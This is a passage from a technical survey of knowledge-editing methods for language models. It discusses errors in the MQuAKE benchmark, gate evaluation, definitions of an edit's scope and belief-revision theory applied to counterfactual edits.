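Each MQuAKE case has its own edits, and its expected answer accounts for only those edits. An editor normally holds the edits for many cases in one memory, where an edit from one case can change the correct answer to another. For example, one case changes the official language of Helsinki from Finnish to Black Speech, the language J. R. R. Tolkien invented for Mordor. Another case makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish, then asks who created the official language of the city where the games company Housemarque is based. Housemarque is based in Helsinki, so the expected answer is Shakespeare, but with both edits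 in memory the correct answer is Tolkien.

Clashes like this cause the 998 faulty cases, which appear when the edits for all 3,000 counterfactual cases are in memory. In these cases, the test treats a correctly applied edit as one applied where it doesn't belong. For example, an editor that correctly applies the Helsinki edit fails the Housemarque case, while one that misses the edit gets credit for answering Shakespeare.

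The problem is worse at the level of single hops. According to the audit, the 3,000 cases contain 9,000 hops, of which 2,985 have no edit of their own. These hops are unedited in the answer key, but nearly half of them (1,399) had a relevant edit in memory from another case.

Edited cases also change the answers to cases that are supposed to be unedited. For example, one case makes the actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen. Another asks which continent his country of citizenship is in and, when unedited, expects the answer Asia, but the first case's edit changes the answer to North America. When Zhong and colleagues applied the edits for just 100 cases, they found such errors in 2,013 of the 3,000 counterfactual cases (67 per cent) and 1,421 of the 1,868 real-change cases (76 per cent). The real-change set is especially prone to these errors because its cases share only 96 different edits.

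These two percentages show what would have happened if someone had tried to test for false fires by adding MQuAKE's unedited cases. Most researchers tested only the edited cases, so this problem did not distort most published scores. But the 998 faulty cases affected every test run before the corrections that put all 3,000 cases' edits in memory.

The audit also found 672 counterfactual cases in which all three versions of the question omit a hop. One chain links the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but the questions only ask which religion Mohler follows. If an edit changes his employer, the answer key lists a new religion, so a model is scored as correct only if it applies the edit to a question that doesn't depend on where he works. The count may be a little high, because Zhong and colleagues searched for missing relations using synonym lists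 they acknowledge are incomplete.

Dataset errors like these lower the scores of good editing methods most. With Vicuna-7B and 1,000 edited cases, correcting the dataset raised GWalk's accuracy by 21 points but MeLLo's by only 0.2, because MeLLo was already failing most of the affected cases for other reasons.

### Masking and the other corrections

Zhong and colleagues fixed the incomplete questions by having a large language model rewrite them all. For the clashes between cases they used masking, which adjusts the memory for each test question:

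1. A program looks up the facts in the question's chain.
2. It checks whether another case edits any fact that this case leaves alone.
3. It hides those edits while the editor answers this question, and leaves the rest in memory.

For the Housemarque question, the program hides the edit about Helsinki's language, which makes Shakespeare the correct answer. It hides at most one edit per hop from a memory that usually holds thousands. After masking, any edit the gate returns for an unedited hop is a false fire, which was not true before.

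The drawback of masking is that the memory differs slightly for every question. A weight editor would need a new set of weights each time, so Zhong and colleagues also selected 6,334 cases that do not interfere with one another. Masking also removes some interactions between edits that a memory-based editor would face in ordinary use. An alternative is to keep a single memory and recompute every expected answer from all the edits in it, which would make Tolkien the correct answer for Housemarque.

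DeepEdit (Wang et al.) had taken a simpler approach, deleting the 998 faulty cases to make MQuAKE-2002. Its harder set, MQuAKE-hard, has an edit at every hop. The MQuAKE team later released a second version of the 3,000-case set. The table compares all these sets and gives the share of unedited hops, calculated from the published counts.

| Test set | Cases | Hops with no edit (%) | Clashes between edited cases |
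|---|---|---|---|
| Original counterfactual set | 3,000 | 33 | 998 cases affected |
| Second version | 3,000 | 29 | Fixed |
| MQuAKE-2002 | 2,002 | About 19 | Affected cases deleted |
| MQuAKE-hard | 429 | 0 | None |
| Remastered, masked | 3,000 | 33 | Masked for each question |
| Remastered, for weight editors | 6,334 | 18 | Only compatible cases kept |

Deleting faulty cases makes the answer key more accurate but the test less sensitive to wrongly applied edits. A clash can occur only at a hop that one case leaves unedited. The 1,065 cases with an edit at every hop were therefore never at risk, and deletion removes mainly cases with unedited hops. MQuAKE-2002 has about half as many unedited hops per case as the original, and MQuAKE-hard has none. IRAKE and CARE got their high scores on these two sets, so those scores give little evidence of how often either editor applies an edit wrongly.

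MQuAKE-2002 and the second version also keep two of the original faults. In the second version, 633 cases have incomplete questions, and the edits for 1,000 cases change the answers in 1,591 of the other 2,000 cases.

### Testing only the edited cases

In the usual MQuAKE test, researchers store the edits from a set of cases in memory and ask only the questions from those cases. An editor can do well on this test even if it often applies edits to questions that need none. Zhong and colleagues list four earlier evaluations, including those of MeLLo and PokeMQA, none of which reported separate scores for edited and unedited cases.

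Zhong and colleagues tested both and found that existing methods often failed by retrieving an unrelated edit for a subquestion about an unedited fact, as MeLLo did in the *Premam* example described earlier. More edits in memory did not always make this worse. With Qwen2.5-7B, MeLLo answered 40.6 per cent of unedited cases correctly with one case's edits in memory and 40.9 per cent with 1,000 cases' edits. Its retriever returns something irrelevant even from a tiny memory, so many of the errors in the one-case test may already come from wrongly retrieved edits. A run with an empty memory would have shown how many.

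Wang and colleagues found that DeepEdit and MeLLo did almost no harm when the memory was filled with edits from other cases, which they described as leaving the answer unchanged. But the audit shows that such edits often do change the answer. Unless Wang and colleagues removed the ones that did, an editor that applied them correctly would have scored lower, and the near-tie with the unedited model would be hard to interpret.

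### An oracle that could not beat a fixed rule

Singh's August 2026 study examined the same gap by calculating how much a perfect gate could gain. It used questions from the benchmark *AKEW* (2024), which draws on CounterFact, MQuAKE and a set of real changes called WikiUpdate. AKEW supplies each edit as a clean triple, a passage of text, and a list of triples that ChatGPT extracted from the passage. The three datasets and three forms make nine settings, with 1,689 queries in all.

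For every query, Singh ran each action INLAY could take. It could recite the stored answer, have the model reason from the retrieved text, or decline to use any edit and let the model answer from its weights. Singh then compared two ways of choosing. The fixed rule recites the stored answer wherever the form of the edit allows it and otherwise reasons from the text. The oracle looks at the results and picks an action that worked, if there was one, so no real gate can beat it. The possible gain from better choices is

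H = (1/N) Σᵢ [maxₐ y(i, a) − y(i, fixed)]

where N is the number of queries and y(i, a) is 1 if action a gives the right answer to query i and 0 if it does not.

H was zero in all nine settings. The table gives the accuracy of both the oracle and the fixed rule, in percentages.

| Dataset | Clean triple | Passage | Extracted triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 100.0 | 90.4 | 84.0 |
| WikiUpdate | 99.6 | 42.8 | 48.0 |
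| MQuAKE | 100.0 | 81.0 | 85.7 |

With clean triples there was very little room for improvement. The other columns are more informative because every other action failed whenever the fixed rule did. Declining gave the right answer to only 19 of the 1,689 queries, and another action also worked for all 19.

Singh explains that the expected answer to every query is the one after the edit, so a model that ignores the edit will nearly always be wrong. This follows from the test's design and would hold for any editor. The experiment confirms it, with no useful exceptions.

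Singh removed the relevant edit from memory for a random half of the sample to create queries where declining was the right action. The possible gain rose from 0 to 0.042, or about 71 queries. For 52 queries, declining was the only action that worked. Nearly all the gain came from the half with missing edits, where the possible gain was 0.079.

Even that is small, given that declining was supposed to be correct for the whole half. Perhaps the model often didn't know the original fact, so declining couldn't produce a right answer, or it often ignored the irrelevant edit without a gate. The published totals do not separate these explanations. Singh describes the test as a check on the mechanism, not an estimate of how much a good gate would help in practice.

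### A verifier that accepted everything

Before running the oracle, Singh tried to improve the gate. INLAY's cross-encoder verifier lowered accuracy on MQuAKE by up to 15.9 points when used as a gate. Recalibrating its threshold reduced the rate of false fires only from 18.33 to 18.22 per cent.

The verifier was saturated, with its scores bunched at the top of the scale. Even wrong matches scored above 0.97, so no threshold on the best score alone could detect the problem.

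Singh's predictor, which looked at all the candidates' scores, did detect it. Nearly three-quarters of its weight was on the gaps between scores, and a strong runner-up counted heavily against a match. The predictor recovered 15.9 points in two of the MQuAKE settings, but each setting had only 63 queries, so that is ten queries. Singh at first believed it was adapting to each query, but the oracle experiment ruled that out, since the fixed rule did equally well with no training. The predictor had mostly learned to override a harmful gate.

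### Whole questions and single hops

Singh concludes that current benchmarks cannot measure whether a gate is right to decline. That is true of the queries in the oracle experiment, which left out questions for which the gate should stay shut, but it is too broad a claim about the benchmarks. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) points out that both CounterFact and ZsRE include such questions, known as locality questions. Singh's own CounterFact results include them, and INLAY changed about 17 per cent of neighbouring facts on GPT-J. Mitchell and colleagues had already tested SERAC's gate on difficult unrelated questions in 2022.

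The audit and the oracle experiment appear to conflict on whether rejecting edits matters because their results are based on different counts. All 3,000 questions in MQuAKE's counterfactual set need at least one edit, so declining to apply an edit never helps a gate that makes one decision per question. An editor that splits those questions makes 9,000 decisions, and the case contains no relevant edit for about a third of them. In the real-change set, where each case has only one edit, the share is 55 per cent.

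In Singh's multi-hop results, INLAY's loop did badly until it could use the model's weights to answer hops that had no edit. Most chains required declining to apply an edit at some hop, even though declining was never the best action for a whole question.

Multi-hop accuracy only indirectly measures whether a gate withholds edits at hops where they do not apply, because a wrong final answer does not show which step failed.

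### What a fair test set would contain

A fair test would include questions that need an edit at every hop, at some hops and at none. The questions that need no edit should still resemble the edits, because a gate can reject random questions on topic alone. The *WALL-E* edits can supply several kinds of question. In the table, the memory holds both edits unless otherwise noted in the first column.

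| Question | Hops where the gate should open |
|---|---|
| Where is the headquarters of the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator? | First and third |
| The same question, with the creator edit removed | None |
| Where was *WALL-E*'s creator born? | First |
| When did *WALL-E* come out? | None |
| Where is the headquarters of the employer of *Toy Story*'s director? | None |

The second row applies Singh's method to a multi-hop question by withholding the edit. The wording does not change, so a gate that has only learned to associate this kind of question with the headquarters edit will fail.

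The test should also score each decision separately. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) does something close to this for a weight editor. It takes 240 two-hop questions with an edit at the first hop and 359 with an edit at the second, and reports accuracy on the edited hop, the unedited hop and the whole question. For a gated editor, researchers could add two rates taken from a log of the gate's decisions:

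- The missed-edit rate is the share of hops needing an edit for which the gate does not supply the right one.
- The false-fire rate is the share of hops needing no edit for which the gate supplies one anyway.

The expected answers should take into account every edit in memory, and researchers should check that each question mentions every hop. They should also run the unedited model on the same questions, because a wrongly applied edit can lower measured accuracy only on questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

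The mix of questions in a test affects how good a gate appears. Suppose one question in a hundred needs an edit, and a gate opens for 90 per cent of those but also wrongly opens for 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 questions, it opens correctly for 90 and wrongly for 495, so about 85 per cent of the edits it supplies do not belong. If every question in the test needs an edit, the same gate scores 90 per cent. If tests reported the two rates separately, anyone running an editor could work out the result for their own mix of questions.

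## Which questions an edit should affect

Counting missed edits or false fires requires first deciding which questions each edit affects. This is easy for the *WALL-E* questions because Wikidata supplies the linking facts and the edits don't change them. It is harder when edits interact, conflict with other facts, or make something likely but not certain.

### Four definitions of scope

Mitchell and colleagues (2022) defined an edit's scope as all inputs whose true label the edit affects. They explicitly include questions about facts that the edit entails, so the question about the Prime Minister's spouse is in scope. SERAC's trouble with such questions therefore comes from how its gate estimates scope. They acknowledge that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, and they let the training pairs specify it, but those pairs left out questions that need a second fact.

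*PokeMQA* uses the narrower definition, which covers only single-fact questions such as "What is the country of origin of hockey?" and "Where did hockey originate?" It leaves out multi-hop questions because their more complex syntax would make the scope harder for a gate to learn.

Cohen and colleagues start from facts instead of questions. They treat the model's knowledge as a set of triples, K, and define the ripple effect of an edit δ as R(δ), the set of triples to inject, modify or delete so that K matches the world after the edit. For example, if the footballer Lionel Messi changes teams, his league may change too, and perhaps his country of residence.

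The fourth definition is implicit in how Chen and colleagues built UniEdit. They count a question as dependent on an edit if the question's chain of facts contains the whole edited triple. If the chain contains only the triple's subject, relation or object, or none of them, the answer should stay the same.

These definitions can disagree about a single question. In the earlier example about the continent where George Orwell died, moving his death to Bucharest leaves the answer as Europe. The question is therefore outside the scope that Mitchell and colleagues define, but inside UniEdit's because the chain runs through the edited fact. Opening the gate does no harm if the answering component can reason from Bucharest to Europe, but an editor that outputs its stored answer would reply "Bucharest".

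### Scope depends on the other facts and edits

Write a(x; K, Z) for the correct answer to question x, given background facts K and a set of edits Z. The broad definition of scope then becomes

S(Z; K) = {x : a(x; K, Z) ≠ a(x; K, ∅)}

where ∅ means that there are no edits. For several edits, Mitchell and colleagues define the scope as the union of the individual scopes, S(z₁) ∪ … ∪ S(zₖ). This is not always right, as an invented illustration shows. One edit changes a person X's country of birth from Austria to Germany, and another changes Germany's official language from German to French. The question is what the official language of X's country of birth is.

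| Edits in memory | X's country of birth | Its official language |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Austria | German |
| Country of birth only | Germany | German |
| Language only | Austria | German |
| Both | Germany | French |

The answer changes to French only when both edits are made, so the question is outside the scope of each edit and outside the union of their scopes. The Orwell case in MQuAKE has the same structure. Its other edit moves Bucharest to North America, and the answer changes from Europe to North America only with both edits.

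The union can also include too much. Suppose the question is "What is the official language of X's country of birth?" and the original answer is German. One edit changes X's country of birth to France, and another makes German the official language of France. The first edit alone would change the answer to French, but with both edits the answer is still German, so the union includes a question whose answer doesn't change.

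A gate that judged each edit's individual scope perfectly would therefore stay shut on the question about X, and the model would give the wrong answer. Training the gate better on the same definition would not help. Scope also depends on the background facts, as the example of Watt's employer showed.

It is also unclear whose background facts should count. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that two people with different beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so judging whether a model responded rationally to an edit requires knowing what else it believed. If a model wrongly believes that James Watt worked in Edinburgh, it reasons correctly when it looks for a headquarters in Edinburgh, but the user still gets a wrong answer. Benchmarks such as MQuAKE take the background facts, K, from Wikidata,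 which suits anyone who wants true answers, but to find out why a model failed, researchers also need to check what it believed about the linking facts.

### When an edit conflicts with the background facts

So far K has stayed fixed, but a counterfactual edit can make that impossible. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo. The model also stores the facts that Tokyo is in Japan and that the tower is in France. The edit is compatible with either fact but not both, so either the tower is now in Japan or Tokyo is now in France.

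Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, built a formal framework around this example. (They are a different team from the one that built IRAKE.) It has three main concepts:

- The **deductive closure** of a set of statements, B(K), is everything that follows from them.
- The **deduction anchor**, here written A, is the part of the model's current knowledge that stays true throughout the edit. These are the background facts.
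- The **editing boundary** is B(A ∪ E), everything that follows from the anchor together with the edit E.

Editing removes whatever the boundary contradicts, then adds the edit and its consequences:

D = {p ∈ K : ¬p ∈ B(A ∪ E)}

K′ = B((K \ D) ∪ E)

where ¬p means "not p", D is the knowledge to remove and K′ is the model's knowledge after the edit. For the result to be consistent, nothing that follows from the remaining knowledge, K \ D, may contradict the editing boundary. If something does, K′ contains every possible statement, since in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Liu and colleagues call this knowledge explosion.

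They then prove that two simple choices of anchor always fail for edits like the one about the tower. The first holds nothing fixed. By itself, the edit contradicts "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", so that statement is removed. But it doesn't contradict "Tokyo is in Japan" or "The Eiffel Tower is in France", so both remain, and the tower ends up in two countries. The second holds fixed everything the edit doesn't directly contradict. The anchor then includes both of those remaining statements, which together conflict with the edit.

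An anchor works if it contains either "Tokyo is in Japan" or "The Eiffel Tower is in France" and leaves out the other. Liu and colleagues prove that a workable anchor always exists by going through the known facts in order and keeping each one that is compatible with the edit and with the facts already kept. The result depends on the order, so their proof does not single out a correct anchor. The tower moves to Japan if the fact about Tokyo comes first, and Tokyo moves to France if the fact about the tower comes first.

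Liu and colleagues attribute the empty anchor to Mitchell and colleagues because they misread that paper's definition of scope, which includes entailed facts as well as paraphrases. A paraphrase-only description fits PokeMQA's definition better, but PokeMQA relies on later reasoning steps to work out the consequences. Liu and colleagues attribute the largest anchor to Cohen and colleagues, which is fairer, because RippleEdits takes the facts around an edit from Wikidata as they stand.

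Liu and colleagues expected a language model with contradictory information to become less certain, rather than start to believe everything. They tested this by telling models that one city was near another in a different country, then asking which country the first city was in. The models became less certain, and the drop seemed larger in models that reason better. But two cities can be near each other and in different countries, so the statement does not strictly contradict anything, and some of the drop may be a sensible response to surprising evidence.

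### Choosing what to give up

Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on this problem since long before language models. The leading theory of belief revision, AGM, takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM splits revision into two steps:

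K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept p, AGM first removes enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply ¬p, which is the contraction K ÷ ¬p, and then adds p. There are usually several ways to remove as little as possible, each leaving a different set of beliefs, called a remainder. A selection function picks the best remainders, and AGM keeps only the beliefs they share. If the remainder that keeps Tokyo in Japan and the one that keeps the tower in France are equally good, neither belief survives, and the right answer to "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" would be "I don't know".

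Most people would find this choice easier, and Gärdenfors's idea of entrenchment explains why. When some beliefs must be given up, they should be those with the least explanatory power and informational value. Far more facts depend on Tokyo being in Japan than on the tower being in France, so the edit should change the tower's country. In Cohen and colleagues' terms, this choice gives the edit the smaller ripple effect. Entrenchment doesn't settle every case. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, and there is no agreed way to decide which of these worlds is closest to ours.

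### Describing an event instead of a bare fact

Liu and colleagues propose replacing the bare fact with a short description of an event that would make it true. For example, if a memory recorded that engineers had taken the Eiffel Tower apart and rebuilt it in Tokyo, it would be clear that Tokyo was still in Japan.

To test the idea, they started with the 21,918 edits in CounterFact. GPT-3.5-turbo removed those that could not happen in the future and wrote events for the remaining 15,157. In one event, the musician Toko Yasuda plays the violin professionally until 2023, takes up the piano in 2024 and prepares for a solo concert in 2025. Each of the 500 events in the test set has five questions. The event doesn't give the answer to one of them, such as how many hours a day Yasuda practises, so the correct response is "I don't know".

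Three language models were more certain of their answers when the prompt contained the event than when it contained only the fact. This is partly because the questions came from the events, which often state the answers. But the result held when Liu and colleagues wrote questions from the triples alone.

They also introduced a training method, Self-Edit. The unedited model writes questions about an event and answers them with the event in its prompt. Training then teaches it to recite the event before answering, without the event in its prompt. The table gives LLaMA-2-7B-chat's scores on questions that the events answer. An automatic measure scores how well the model's answers agree with the events, from 0 to 1.

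| Method | 1 event | 10 events | 59 events | 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.347 | 0.349 | 0.345 | 0.356 |
| GRACE, at its better setting | 0.441 | 0.443 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Events in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.662 | 0.495 | Too long for the prompt |
| Self-Edit | 0.523 | 0.519 | 0.523 | 0.517 |

Putting the event in the prompt worked much better than Self-Edit until the prompt filled up with irrelevant events. A memory-based editor might preserve most of that advantage by storing the events and retrieving only the relevant one, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

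The model did not learn from events where an edit's consequences stop. On questions that the events leave open, Self-Edit's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.31 for question answering and 0.27 for sentence completion. These questions make up one fifth of the total, so a model that always answered "I don't know" would score 0.33. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a vague event can leave the background facts ambiguous, and that they did not try listing those facts by hand.

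### Corrections and changes

An event description also makes clear whether the world has changed or the old record was wrong. Belief-revision theorists call the first case update and the second revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If she learns that the table holds a book, she should conclude that it holds no magazine. If she learns that somebody has since put a book there, she should not draw that conclusion, because the magazine may already have been there.

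The theory of update handles this by changing each possible situation separately, which *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) describes as pointwise. If a table has either a book or a magazine on it, adding a book leaves the first situation unchanged and turns the second into a table with both. The table then certainly has a book on it, but it may or may not have a magazine.

A fact triple doesn't record whether an edit reflects a change in the world or corrects an error. If an edit changes the UK's head of government from Johnson to Sunak because the office changed hands, the answer to "Who was Prime Minister in 2020?" is still Johnson. But if the edit corrects a wrong name entered for 2020, that question is within its scope. The triple could be worded the same in both cases, so no gate could distinguish them from the triple alone.

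Benchmark designers can run into the same problem. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) describes an experiment that changes who a woman's husband is and then checks several facts that the edit supposedly entails. One is that she is the new husband's wife, which does follow. Another is that he is the father of her children, which might be true if the edit corrected an error but would usually be false if she had remarried.

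### Consequences that are only likely

All the definitions above treat a question as either affected or not, but many facts only make others more probable. Hase and colleagues ask how learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous. The probability should change somewhat, but even experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

To get definite answers, they invented a world. They took subjects and relations from Wikidata, specified which relations influence which others, and generated 204 million tokens of text from the result. A person's place of education, for example, influences their occupation. They trained a small model with 83 million parameters on this text and fitted a statistical model to the same data to serve as an ideal reasoner. The ideal reasoner computes the probability of an occupation by averaging over the places where the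 person might have studied:

p(job | person) = Σ p(job | school) · p(school | person)

where the sum runs over all the schools. An edit counts as strong new evidence about the school, and the formula gives the new probability of each job.

Hase and colleagues then edited the small model by fine-tuning a few of its weights. In one case, they changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates studied. In the invented world, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change. Across all edits that should have changed a related answer in this way, the model learned the edited fact every time but answered the related question correctly only 1 per cent of the time.

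This result came from a weight editor on a very small model, so it has no direct bearing on gates. The ideal reasoner's answers are more relevant because they show that scope can be a matter of degree. For example, an edit might lower the probability of an occupation from 90 to 60 per cent. The best answer would stay the same, so the broad definition would put the question outside the edit's scope, but a model that reports its confidence should still take the edit into account. None of the gates described earlier can represent a partial effect like this.

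### A narrow gate with reasoning behind it

The broad definition is right for judging final answers but a poor target for a gate. To apply it, the gate would need the background facts, the other edits and a decision about which facts to give up. With decomposition, the gate can keep PokeMQA's narrow scope and only decide whether a stored edit answers the current single-fact question, while the reasoning steps work out everything that follows from the edit.

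The narrow scope depends only on a subject and a relation, which are usually clear from a question's wording. It also makes the union of scopes accurate, because two edits with different subjects or relations answer different single-fact questions, so adding one to the memory does not change which questions the other answers. In the illustration about X, the model first looks up X's country of birth and gets Germany from one edit. It then looks up Germany's official language and gets French from the other. Each question is easy to match to its edit, although neither edit alone would have changed the final answer.

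Decomposing a question also implicitly chooses between conflicting background facts. Suppose an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. If the question of which country the tower is in is split into which city it is in and which country that city is in, the answers are Tokyo and then Japan. This keeps the fact that Tokyo is in Japan and drops the old fact that the tower is in France, which is sensible here. But the choice is a by-product of the order of the questions, and a different split can reverse it.

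### Single facts that follow from an edit

"Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" is a single-fact question, so a model is unlikely to split it into sub-questions. It is also not a paraphrase of an edit about the tower's city, so the narrow gate does not apply the edit, and the model answers "France".

Much of what Cohen and colleagues call logical generalization involves questions that look as simple as the edit but require inference from it. For instance, changing a woman's mother can also change the answer to "Who are her siblings?" Being able to reason well doesn't help if the model answers such a question without reasoning.

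An editor could partly fix this with a list of which relations depend on which others. Before answering a question about a subject's country, it would also look for edits to the subject's city, and before answering one about siblings, it would look for edits to who the subject's mother is. This is wider than PokeMQA's scope but still only requires looking up one subject and a few relations. It fails when the edit has a different subject. For example, if an edit gives the mother another child, a question about the subject's siblings names neither the mother nor the new child.

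### Reversed relations

Reversing a relation also changes the subject. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested edits such as changing "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England". After this edit, the answer to the reversed question, "What is the capital of England?", should be Paris. With AlphaEdit, LLaMA-3-8B recalled 98.45 per cent of the edits in the original direction but 0.88 per cent in reverse. With IKE, it answered 51.78 per cent of the reversed questions correctly.

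With IKE, the model failed on nearly half of these questions even when given the right edit. This is a concern for the narrow-scope proposal because finding the edit is only part of the problem. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that models able to fill in missing words in any order, not just left to right, can also have trouble with reversed questions, and proposes editing each statement from both directions.

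The expected answers depend on background rules too. The edit does not mention London, the existing capital of England, and displaces it only because a country normally has one capital. Xu and colleagues therefore ask for a name only when the reversed relation has a single answer. If an edit changes who wrote *The Trial*, they ask whether the new author wrote it and expect a yes, because that person may have written other books.

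The easiest solution for a memory-based editor is to store the edit in both directions, as the system described in *OneEdit* (2024) does. When a relation is reversible, such as "wife" and "husband", the system creates the reversed triple, checks both triples for conflicts with its knowledge graph, and edits the model with both. This adds only one triple per edit and lets a gate that recognizes only paraphrases find either direction.

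### Edits that remove a fact

The usual notation for an edit, (s, r, o → o*), always includes a new object, but sometimes a fact stops being true and nothing replaces it. Hase and colleagues give the example that the British Prime Minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, which does not imply any particular new address.

The narrow gate can find such an edit easily, since "Where does the Prime Minister live?" is a direct question about it, but the difficulty comes after retrieval. In most of the editors described earlier, the model answers from its weights when the gate returns nothing, and its weights still hold the old address. In a graph that holds only edits, deleting the arrow would therefore restore the old answer. The memory needs an explicit record that the fact is no longer true, and the editor has to treat that record differently from finding no edit.

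Ordinary replacements also remove facts. When Sunak replaces Johnson, the correct answer to "What office does Boris Johnson hold?" changes. But if a memory stores only the new sentence, "The head of government of the United Kingdom is Rishi Sunak", a search is unlikely to match the question to that sentence because it doesn't contain Johnson's name. Storing the old object along with the new one would fix this with little overhead.

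Decomposition can even bring back a removed fact. Suppose an edit records that the Eiffel Tower is not in France, without giving its new location. The model generates a subquestion about which city the tower is in, answers "Paris" from its weights, then generates one about which country Paris is in and arrives at France. In belief revision, removing a belief also means giving up enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who stops believing that George is a criminal and so can't go on believing that he is a mass murderer. Answering a chain of forward questions doesn't involve checking whether the answers imply a removed fact. The editor would have to compare its final answer with the recorded removals, then determine which earlier step to reject.

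### Deriving the consequences in advance

The alternative is to store an edit's consequences in advance, as RULE-KE does. This handles the single-fact questions that decomposition tends to miss, such as which country the Eiffel Tower is in. *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (2024), which introduced RULE-KE, also notes that decomposition does badly on questions that are hard to split.

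UniEdit, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, shows how much such rules would have to cover. It draws on about 2,400 relations, compared with 37 in MQuAKE and 54 in RippleEdits. Checking every ordered pair of relations for a dependency would mean checking about 5.8 million pairs, though most would be obviously irrelevant. The benchmark's dependent questions include multi-hop questions, reversed relations, other names for the subject or object, and two chains of facts that lead to the same entity. Many combine several of these, and a single question can use an alias, reverse the edited relation and then continue for another hop.

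The list of derived facts doesn't need to cover all these combinations, which would be impossible anyway. If the memory already contains the reversed triple, a question that reverses the edit and then adds a hop becomes an ordinary two-hop question, which decomposition can handle. It therefore makes sense to derive only reversals and close logical consequences in advance, and to work out longer chains when a question requires them.

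Derived facts still become outdated when the facts behind them change. Belief-revision theory can track this by separating a belief base, the beliefs someone holds independently, from beliefs that merely follow from it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote in favour, but Bob no longer does.

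A memory that stores derived triples as ordinary edits behaves like Abe, because it keeps them after someone deletes the edit they came from. To behave like Bob, it needs to record where each derived triple came from, as described in the section on knowledge graphs.
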